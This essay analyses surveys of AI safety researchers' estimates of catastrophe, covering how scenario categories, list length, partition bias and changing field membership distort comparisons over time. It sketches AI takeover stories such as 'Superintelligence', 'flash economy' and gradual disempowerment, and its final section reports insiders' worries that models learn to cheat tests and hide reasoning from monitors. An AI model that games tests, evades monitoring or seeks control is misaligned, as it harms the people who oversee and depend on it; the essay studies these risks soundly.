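| "Superintelligence" | Misaligned AI takeover | Loss of control (Conjecture) | Good, but the later categories also cover part 2 |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Misaligned AI takeover | Loss of control (Conjecture) | Good, but the later categories also cover "Superintelligence" |
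| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | Misaligned AI takeover, in some versions | Loss of control, in some versions | Partial, since nobody may ever "take over" |
| War | None of the five | Nuclear war from any cause (the tournament) | None |
| Misuse | AI-enabled human takeover; AI-enabled bioterrorism | Extreme centralisation of power (Saeri and colleagues) | Splits |
| Other | Better futures; digital sentience; some cases of human takeover | Competition that leads to unsafe releases (Saeri and colleagues) | Splits |

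War is the clearest example of a scenario category without a match. Summit attendees chose relations between China and the US as one of the fields most in need of resources, but that is a field of work rather than a scenario, and it could help prevent several kinds of catastrophe.

### Where would human takeover have gone in 2020?

Suppose a general uses an army of obedient robots to overthrow the government, and the new regime lasts for ever. Most respondents in 2020 would probably have counted this as misuse, because the text the organisers cited for that option mentions authoritarians. But small changes to the story would put it in a different category.

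If the general wins power in a war that would not have happened without AI, the survey's definition of misuse excludes the case, which belongs under war. If the robots later stop obeying and take over themselves, the case becomes a misalignment scenario. If an elected government uses legal surveillance to slowly make itself impossible to remove, a respondent might choose "other" without thinking of "misuse". Some respondents evidently did use "other" this way, since their descriptions included societies too stable to escape a bad order.

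The war and misuse categories also overlap. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* excludes from its misuse category any misuse in a war "that would not have occurred without developments in AI". If one side released an AI-designed plague in a war that would have started anyway, the exclusion would not apply, so the scenario would count as misuse. It would also fit the survey's definition of the war option, which covers a war that was exacerbated by AI and would not have been catastrophic without it.

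Because of these ambiguities, nobody can work out from the published results how much probability respondents gave human takeover in 2020. The mean was 15% to 18% for misuse and 25% for "other". Human takeover could have accounted for almost none or nearly all of this, so its mean could have been anywhere from about 0% to 40% or a little more, not counting any cases under war. The strong support in 2026 for more work on human takeover might therefore reflect a new worry, or an older one that was not named separately in 2020.

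The 2020 category could also hide a real change in researchers' views. A researcher who used to fear terrorists with engineered viruses and now fears coups would give "misuse" the same share as before, although she could express the difference in the summit survey.

Attendees at the summit used yet another category in their memos, "risks from aligned AI", which covers concentration of power, entrenched authoritarian rule, and lock-in, where a society can no longer change course. In all three, the AI systems do what their users want. The category includes both a coup and an accidental lock-in, although only the coup involves anyone misusing AI.

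### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over their future little by little, as AI systems take over the work that used to make people necessary. No AI or human has to seize power for this to happen. Jan Kulveit and colleagues popularised the term in 2025, almost five years after the scenario survey.

Gradual disempowerment is close to part 1 of *What failure looks like*. In both, humans hand over more and more of society to machines, often get richer for a while, and have no obvious moment at which to object. But the 2020 description of part 1 requires AI systems to pursue easy-to-measure goals "rather than the goals humans actually care about". Gradual disempowerment doesn't require this. Suppose every company replaces its staff with AI systems that faithfully do what the owners ask, and the government does the same with its soldiers and officials.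 The government can now collect taxes from machines and no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Most people have lost their bargaining power even though every system is obedient.

A respondent who had this in mind in 2020 could have chosen part 1, because company profits are an easily measured goal, or "other", because no AI in the story has goals that its owner didn't intend. Some respondents described a slow erosion of institutions and human abilities under "other". The description also says that humans lose "some" influence in part 1, while in part 2 they go extinct or lose all of it. No option fitted a respondent who expected humans to lose all influence without any AI seeking power.

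In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, advanced AI causes an abrupt disaster, for example through an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up through a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. Kasirzadeh argues that people who discuss existential risk from AI often neglect the accumulative type.

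"Accumulative" catastrophe and gradual disempowerment are different scenarios. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe results from disruptions that add up, whereas people could lose their influence in a calm and prosperous world without any disruption. In a poll that offered only "decisive" and "accumulative", gradual disempowerment would probably count as accumulative, along with part 1. Part 2 would be harder to place, because the dependence on AI builds up slowly but the collapse is quick.

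The 2026 summit's main question covered permanent disempowerment, which could result from a misaligned AI takeover, a human takeover or a slow drift. An attendee who expected a slow drift could include it in her risk estimate, but for the question about resources she would have had to decide whether it counted as a "misaligned AI takeover".

### Several features in one option

The 2020 options also combine features that can vary independently. Discussions of takeover scenarios since then have separated at least three: whether AI makes a sudden jump in ability, whether one system or many end up in control, and what goals the systems have. The first two give four combinations, of which the survey covered only two:

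| | One AI system ends up in control | Many AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | "Superintelligence" | "Flash economy" |
| No sudden jump | "Soft takeoff" that ends with one winner | Parts 1 and 2 of *What failure looks like* |

"Flash economy" is a story by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months. They agree to divide up the Earth, and each runs a large part of some industry to maximise production. In the first year, people get free housing and food. By the second year, people depend completely on the machines and can no longer resist them. Eventually the machines use up or destroy things that humans need but the machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

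In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" story, many AI systems are already at work throughout the economy when one of them buys more computing hardware than its competitors. It uses the hardware to improve itself, gets further ahead, and can eventually defeat all opposition. The ending resembles "Superintelligence", but it happens in a world very different from today's.

A respondent who believed in either story had to choose between the closest listed scenario and "other", so two people with the same beliefs could have chosen differently.

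The scenarios also involve different kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, an AI learns exactly the goal its makers trained it to pursue, but the goal turns out to be a bad one. In inner misalignment, it learns some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Part 1 involves outer misalignment and part 2 inner misalignment, but "Superintelligence" could involve either. A researcher who is sure that inner misalignment will be the cause, but has no idea how fast AI will improve, would have to spread her probability over at least two options, so her answers would look undecided even though she is certain about what she considers most important.

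This also makes it harder to interpret the 69% of respondents who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". One researcher might have lowered it because they no longer expected a sudden jump. Another might still expect one, but think that several systems will make it at about the same time, and so be just as worried about a sudden takeover as before. The organisers noted in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and that naming one of them after the book was probably a mistake.

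Clarke tried a different classification in August 2022. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* has one category for misaligned AI that seeks power, which would include part 2, "Superintelligence" and both stories missing from the survey. It describes this as the most discussed source of risk, and presents the scheme as a quick attempt that needs improvement. This broad category is easier to match with the summit's "misaligned AI takeover", but it loses the differences in speed and number that the 2020 options captured, though clumsily.

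A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, instead drew a tree of pathways. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that users can set their own probability for each pathway, then see how much their overall estimate depends on each assumption and where they differ from someone else. The team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their views, so it required every part of the tree to be a mathematical statement about an event in some set of possible worlds.

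In principle, a tree of scenarios solves much of the matching problem. If one person estimates the probabilities of coups and bioterrorism separately, and another estimates only misuse as a whole, the first person's estimates can be added up and compared with the second's, provided the branches don't overlap. But the tree includes only the views of people who choose to fill it in, and listing more branches may change their answers.

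### The car that wouldn't start

Psychologists have known about this last problem since the 1970s. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to organise everything that could go wrong with a system. The example was a car that fails to start.

The task closely resembled the 2020 survey. Students had to suppose that a car had failed to start 100 times and estimate how many of these failures had each cause. One group of 93 saw six causes and "all other problems". A second group of 29 saw a tree without three of the six, so that starter, ignition and mischief (such as vandalism) now came under "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

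| Cause | Full list | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not listed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

If the second group had allowed for everything missing from its list, it would have given "other" the sum of the last four figures in the first column, 46.8%. It gave "other" 14.0%, and most of the missing probability went to the causes still on the list.

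Knowing about cars hardly helped when the psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 who saw the shortened list assigned 21.5% to "other", while the answers of 13 others who saw the full list imply that it should have been 44.1%. These groups are small, but the result suggests that expertise may not protect against the effect.

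In 2020, respondents gave "other" a mean of 25%. If safety researchers resemble the mechanics, they would have given the unlisted scenarios considerably more had the organisers spelled them out. The 25% is therefore probably too low, though the size of the error is less certain. Doubling it, as the mechanics' results might suggest, would be too much, because the AI researchers knew the list was incomplete and several described what was missing.

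Another experiment in *Fault trees* is relevant to the split between coups and bioterrorism. When the psychologists presented one branch of the tree as two separate branches, people attributed more failures to the two combined than to the single branch. Adding detail without splitting a branch made little difference.

The length of a list may even affect estimates of the overall risk. Slovic and colleagues report that students who saw a shortened fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. A survey that describes ten ways AI could destroy civilisation before asking how likely this is might therefore get a higher estimate than one that describes three.

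### The pull towards an even split

Later psychologists attributed such results to a habit of starting from equal probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates in a competition will give each a 10% chance of winning. This starting point, the "ignorance prior", depends on how many possibilities the person has in mind. Estimates therefore tend to shift with how a question divides up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence.

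*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes a classic demonstration by Fox and Rottenstreich in which people judge the same event differently depending on how the question is worded. People tend to think of two possibilities when asked how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, and their answers drift towards 1/2. If they are asked instead how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven days, and their answers drift towards 1/7.

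The effect also appears when people have some relevant information. In another of the original experiments, participants read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and then estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They confirmed most of the findings on probability estimates, including the one about the job applicant, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the original claim that the wording also changes which bets people choose.

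The pull is stronger when people know less about the subject, according to research cited in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*. The 2020 respondents were specialists, but most had little confidence in their estimates.

The mean answers for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an even split over six options would give each one. This is weaker evidence of partition dependence than it looks, because the individual answers were far from even. Only 4% of respondents gave every scenario more than 10%, so at most about three of the 75 could have split their probability evenly.

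A weaker pull could still have affected almost everyone. A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of the even share and what the person really believes:

answer = w × (100% ÷ number of options) + (1 − w) × belief

If w is 0, the list has no effect, and if w is 1, the person splits evenly. With six options, no answer can be lower than w × 16.7%, even for a scenario the person considers impossible. In the survey, 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. If the pull was equally strong for every option, w can't have been higher than 5 ÷ 16.7, or 30%, for these respondents.

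### How a split can look like a change of mind

Take an invented respondent with a pull of 30%, the most that the model allows for those 77%. She believes that misuse has a 20% share of the risk: 12% for human takeover and 8% for everything else, including bioterrorism. On the 2020 list, misuse is one option out of six:

Misuse: 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.7 × 20% = 19.0%

A later survey replaces misuse with two options, so that there are seven in all and the even share is 14.3%:

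Human takeover: 0.3 × 14.3% + 0.7 × 12% = 12.7%

Other misuse: 0.3 × 14.3% + 0.7 × 8% = 9.9%

The two together now get 22.6%, up from 19.0%, and each of the other five options loses 0.7 points. Her beliefs haven't changed.

Merging options has the opposite effect, and here the consequences for the 2020 results are larger. Three of the six options were about misaligned AI, so an even split gives misalignment 50%. This is exactly the total that the median respondent gave it. Suppose our respondent really does believe that misaligned AI accounts for half of the risk. On the 2020 list she answers 50%:

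0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 50% = 50%

Now a new survey offers a single option for "misaligned AI takeover", as the summit organisers did, alongside war, misuse and "other". The even share for misalignment falls to 25%:

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 42.5%

A reader comparing the two surveys would see a 7.5-point drop and might conclude that safety researchers had become less worried about misalignment. The median of 50% could well match the even share by coincidence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents with few opinions would have produced the same number.

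### What comparable categories would need

The simplest improvement would be to keep the wording of a few broad categories fixed and add new scenarios inside them. Human takeover and bioterrorism could both go under misuse. If respondents divided their probability first among the broad categories and then among the scenarios within each, researchers could add a new scenario every year without changing the number of options in the first step.

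The broad categories would still need a rule for mixed cases, such as the general whose robots turn on him. One option is to classify a catastrophe by who held power when recovery became impossible. The general's case would then be a human takeover if he was still in charge at that point, and an AI takeover if the robots were. The rule fails for part 1 and for gradual disempowerment, where there may be no such point, so these would need their own category. Testing the questions in advance may not reveal all such problems. The 2020 organisers revised theirs after several rounds of trial runs, and their scenarios still overlapped.

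Organisers could also ask separately about each feature of a scenario: how suddenly AI improves, how many systems end up in control, and whether any human wanted the result. This would show which part of "Superintelligence" people have come to doubt. But combining all the features into complete scenarios quickly becomes impractical. One reader of the 2020 results was building a survey from scenario "dimensions", each with three or four possible conditions, and found that they produced tens of millions of combinations. Twelve dimensions with four conditions each would give nearly 17 million (4¹²).

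Intent needs a separate question because destructive competition can occur without anyone misusing anything or wanting the outcome, even if the AI systems are perfectly obedient. AI Impacts lists destructive competition as a scenario, and it resembles Dafoe's value erosion.

The route to a catastrophe should also be kept separate from the number of deaths. A reader commenting on the summit results quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. If he is right, about three quarters of takeovers would not count as extinction in a survey like the tournament, though many might kill enough people to count as a catastrophe.

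Finally, any new list needs a way to compare its results with those from the old one. An organiser could randomly give half of the respondents the 2020 options and the other half the new ones, then compare the totals. With only 30 people in each half, and answers as spread out as those for "Superintelligence" were in 2020, a difference would have to reach about eight points to stand out from chance, which is more than either of the shifts in the examples above. Having the same people fill in both lists a few weeks apart would be better, because differences between people would no longer obscure the effect of the list.

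## Did researchers change their minds, or did different researchers answer?

Published results can't settle this, because no survey has asked the same group of safety researchers the same question about catastrophe several years apart. Some individuals have certainly changed their minds. But the field has nearly tripled since 2022, and survey organisers have recruited respondents in very different ways, so the average answers could have changed considerably even if nobody had changed their mind.

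### How an average can move by itself

Suppose a field has two camps. Everyone in the first puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and everyone in the second puts it at 50%. The second camp starts out as 20% of the field:

(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 18%

Over the next few years most newcomers join the second camp, until it makes up 40%:

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 26%

The mean has risen by eight points, although nobody has changed their mind. The median is still 10% because the middle respondent still belongs to the first camp.

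A small change in the mix of researchers can still move the median a lot. If the second camp grows from 49% of the field to 51%, the mean rises by less than a point, but the median jumps from 10% to 50%. Real answers are more spread out, so a real median moves in smaller steps.

Turnover can also hide a change of mind. Take the field with a mean of 26%, and suppose that everyone becomes more worried by five points, so that the camps are now at 15% and 55%. Meanwhile the second camp shrinks from 40% of the field to 27.5%:

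(0.725 × 15%) + (0.275 × 55%) = 26%

Everyone who stayed has raised their estimate, and the mean is the same as before.

### A bigger field with different employers

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. These rough numbers come from adding up the staff of organisations known for safety work. The count listed 10 technical staff at CHAI, but a researcher there said it had about 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on relevant topics.

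If the totals are roughly right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people, or nearly two thirds, joined after the 2022 count. Similarly, most respondents to AE Studio's survey in early 2024 had less than two years in the field, so they had arrived after both of the early surveys.

Non-technical staff have also grown from a quarter of the field to about 45%. In May 2021, governance and strategy researchers gave much lower estimates of the risk from misalignment than technical researchers did. If technical researchers averaged 40% and non-technical staff 20% (invented figures), this shift alone would lower the mean from 35% to 31%.

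Seniority may have the opposite effect. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reanalyzes data AI Impacts collected from machine learning researchers in 2022, found that those with five years' experience or less considered advanced AI riskier than more experienced researchers did. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America were also more worried than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. An influx of young researchers from North American universities could therefore raise a survey's average level of concern. The pattern is less certain among safety researchers, since young people who aren't worried about AI mostly don't take jobs in AI safety.

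Employers have changed even more than the people. Organisations founded in 2021 or later employ about three quarters of the technical staff in the 2025 count. Anthropic, one of the largest, didn't exist when Clarke and colleagues sent out their survey. Many of these staff moved from older organisations, so they aren't all new to the field. But anyone who reused the 2020 list of organisations would miss most of the people now doing technical work.

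Several organisations on the early lists have closed or shrunk. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty barred the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring or raising funds. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. FHI had supplied ten of the 27 people who named an employer in May 2021, and their median answer on misalignment was the lowest of any group. The group averages in *Existential risk from AI survey results* imply that without those ten, the mean would have been about 45% instead of 40%. Many of FHI's former staff still work on the same questions elsewhere, but an organiser who recruits through employers will find only some of them.

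MIRI, whose staff gave the highest answers and made up a much larger share of respondents in May 2021 than in 2020, has moved away from technical research. Its team was largest in 2020. According to MIRI (2024), it cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, then turned to communications and governance in 2023. By the end of 2025, it had about seven people in communications, a governance team, and only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). A survey restricted to technical researchers would now probably leave out most of the staff of the field's most pessimistic well-known organisation.

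At OpenAI, the most worried safety staff may have been the most likely to leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. If so, average concern among OpenAI's safety staff would have fallen even if no one who stayed became less worried. Kokotajlo also warned those who stayed about groupthink, because the majority at a company shapes what counts as a reasonable view. If groupthink made them less worried, that would be a real change of mind, but in a survey of OpenAI staff it would look the same as the effect of the departures.

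OpenAI has since broken up several safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* lists superalignment, AGI readiness and preparedness. Members of a disbanded team don't always leave the company. When OpenAI closed a smaller group that promoted the company's mission, it moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. They would still be at OpenAI, but a survey organiser might no longer identify them as safety researchers.

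The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which was on the 2020 list, has had major leadership changes and refocused its research. Even when the same organization is listed again, different people may work there.

### Five ways to find respondents

| How people came to take part | Survey | Who is likeliest to end up in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation from a list | 2020 survey, May 2021 survey | Staff of well-known organisations |
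| Paid entry | Tournament, 2022 | People who can spare several hours a week for months |
| Job at one company | Conjecture, 2023 | People who share the company's outlook |
| Open forum post | AE Studio, 2024 | Regular forum readers, including many newcomers |
| Place at an event | 2026 summit survey | Leaders whom the organisers know |

Even the two invited lists depended to different degrees on other people's judgement. Bensinger relied on contacts to pass on his questions, and FHI's contact chose to include a fairly large group, of whom perhaps five to eight didn't really fit the description. One researcher, who received the 2020 survey along with some former colleagues, suspected that it had gone to a broader audience than Bensinger's, and theorized that people with less expertise defer more to what they think is the expert consensus.

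Deference matters for measuring change because, if many respondents defer to one respected researcher, that researcher's change of mind could move dozens of answers. Another reader suggested asking respondents for two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The reader expected the second set of answers to be closer together. With both numbers, an organiser could also see whether people had found new reasons to worry or had merely noticed that others were worrying.

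An open call reaches only the people who happen to see it, which here meant people who read the forum. AE Studio made a donation for each reply, which may have brought in readers who would otherwise have ignored the post. Berg calculated that the donations came to $120 to $240 per hour of a researcher's time, and stopped them on 9 March 2024, after this and related surveys had raised about $10,000.

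Followers of whoever publicises an open survey can dominate its sample. AI Safety Support ran an open survey in early 2021 for people interested in the field. One of its organisers later estimated, from when the replies arrived, that half came from followers of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the group had repeated the survey a year later without Miles's help, the answers might have changed a lot simply because different people responded.

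The summit survey is the hardest to compare with the earlier ones. Readers have criticised the summit's guest list as too narrow, but even a balanced list of leaders would differ from a list of researchers. People who become leaders may have been more worried to begin with, better at persuading others, or older.

### How much could the silent majority matter?

If r is the share of people who replied, the mean for everyone invited is:

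r × (mean of those who replied) + (1 − r) × (mean of those who didn't)

In May 2021, 38% of the people invited replied. If the mean answer of those who didn't reply was ten points away from the respondents' mean, the mean for everyone invited would differ from the respondents' mean by about six points. In 2020, 56% replied, so the same ten-point gap would make a difference of about four points.

| Mean for everyone invited | May 2021, misalignment question | 2020, any AI catastrophe |
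|---|---|---|
| If the others think like those who replied | 40% | 23% |
| If the others average half as much | 28% | 18% |
| If the others all say 0% | 15% | 13% |
| If the others all say 100% | 77% | 57% |

The last two rows are wildly unrealistic, but they show how little we can conclude from the replies alone. The second row is believable because people who think the risk is low have less reason to spend time on a survey about it. For the May 2021 mean to fall to the earlier survey's 23%, the 73 or so people who didn't reply would need to average about 13%, a third of the average among those who did.

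If more than half of a group replies to a survey, their answers limit what the whole group's median could be. In 2020, 60 of the 135 people didn't reply. If all 60 had given lower answers than everyone else, the median for the whole group would be the eighth-lowest answer among the 75 who replied, and if all 60 had given higher answers, it would be the eighth-highest (assuming that all 75 answered the question). In May 2021, most people didn't reply, so the whole group's median could in principle have been anywhere.

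Below those extremes, a high response rate helps less than one might expect. Go back to the two camps, and suppose that each makes up half of the people invited, so the true mean is 30%. If people in the worried camp are twice as likely to reply, they make up two thirds of the respondents:

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 37%

This holds whether 38% or 56% of people reply overall, because only the ratio of the two camps' response rates matters. A higher overall response rate does limit how far that ratio can get from 1, since no more than 100% of either camp can reply.

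Bensinger's data weakly suggest that most people who didn't reply to the survey hadn't simply run out of time. About 30% of those who received it on 3 or 4 May replied, compared with about 28% of those who received it between 15 and 17 May. These rates leave out anyone who didn't name an employer.

Measuring change depends on the bias staying the same between surveys. If worried people were twice as likely to reply in both 2020 and 2026, both results would be too high, but the difference between them could still be about right. It is hard to assume the bias stayed the same when one survey was emailed to researchers and the other was part of preparing for a meeting. AE Studio's survey has no response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post.

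### Asking the same people twice

Repeated answers from the same people remove turnover from the comparison. They also make small changes much easier to detect. The 59 answers in the summit survey had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24 points. If two surveys each reach 59 different people with answers this spread out, their means have to differ by about nine points to stand out from chance:

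2 × 24 × √(2 ÷ 59) ≈ 9

If the same 59 people answer both times, and their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, about four points is enough:

2 × 24 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 59) ≈ 4

Very few people who work on AI risk have published two probability estimates for the same event. Carlsmith is the clearest case, and he changed his mind. In April 2021 he put the probability that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

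It is harder to tell whether Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, has changed his mind. In a comment on Bensinger's results, the keeper of a collection of published estimates noted that the survey's figures were lower than Shlegeris's. In 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He may have become less worried, more worried or neither, because a ten-year forecast leaves out everything that could happen later.

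The *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) was last updated three months before the 2020 survey, so it could serve as a starting point for asking the same people again. Its maintainer was surprised that the May 2021 results ranked roughly fourth-highest against about 15 earlier estimates, although many of those came from people at the same organisations. But people who publish their estimates may differ from colleagues who keep theirs private. People who reconsider an estimate also have more reason to announce a new figure than to confirm the old one, so published updates probably exaggerate how often people change their minds.

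MIRI said in 2024 that its view had changed over the previous few years, but it gave no probability. It had come to see alignment research as far too slow to prevent disaster, and it now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI. MIRI also gave up most of the research it had done for two decades, which leaves little reason to doubt that its leaders meant what they said. But the five MIRI respondents in May 2021 already had a median of 70%, so MIRI may have changed its view of what could still help more than its view of how great the danger was.

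A few safety researchers gave repeated estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. But the group concerned about AI risk had only 11 members, and they spent the eight weeks between their first and last estimates debating people chosen for disagreeing with them. Their answers can't show whether researchers who went on with their normal work changed their minds.

### What the longitudinal panel can show so far

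The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger, and it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* reports more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, so the panel doesn't represent safety researchers in particular.

The institute has reported one comparison of repeated answers, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. They answered in summer 2025 and again in April or May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered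 both times:

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

These are real changes of mind, since the same people answered. Among the 264, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two separate polls would have shown only the small net rise.

But the scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. Someone who moved from level 8 to level 9 might expect AI either to cure most diseases or to take over the world. A majority of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

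Panels have turnover too, because some members skip rounds. The 264 people with matched answers are less than three quarters of the 360 or more experts and superforecasters. If those who skipped a round had changed their minds more than the others, for example because they had lost interest in the subject, the matched answers would not show it.

Questions can change too. The institute corrected its first report after a reader called titotal pointed out an error in how it had framed one question. The question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgement rather than state their own beliefs. An organiser who fixes a flawed question before repeating it will get better answers but can't compare them directly with the old ones.

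The panel's questions about catastrophe have only one set of answers so far, from May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports no earlier round to compare them with. They could become a useful baseline because they ask about slow and rapid AI progress separately. Suppose a panellist gives a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, as the median expert did, and assumes that these are the only possibilities. If she first thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and later a 60% chance, her overall estimate nearly doubles:

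(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 3.6%

(0.4 × 2%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 6.8%

Her two conditional answers are the same, so she has changed her mind about how fast AI will improve but not about how dangerous a given speed would be. The surveys of safety researchers asked only for a total, so they couldn't have distinguished these two kinds of change.

### Why memories are weaker evidence

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents recalled lowering their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Such recollections give the direction of a change but not its size, and even the direction may be wrong. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 30 lowered their estimate, 20 raised it and 50 kept it the same, and that most of them know the scenario has gone out of fashion. If half of the 50 mistakenly remember a higher estimate, 55 people will report a drop, whereas a comparison with their earlier answers, if anyone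 had kept them, would show only 30.

The advantage of recollections is that an organiser can collect them immediately instead of waiting years. They are most useful when people can check them against something they wrote at the time, such as a blog post or an old survey reply.

### Fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their reasons. Training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

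Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that these fears exist at both companies, but the sources were not a sample of employees. The report gives no figure for how many employees share the fears, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. The sources were also talking about whether particular models were safe to release, not how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

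There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. The account of the 2024 departures from OpenAI came from one former employee, Kokotajlo. Axios had more sources in 2026, which means that it found more people willing to talk, but not necessarily that more of the staff were worried.
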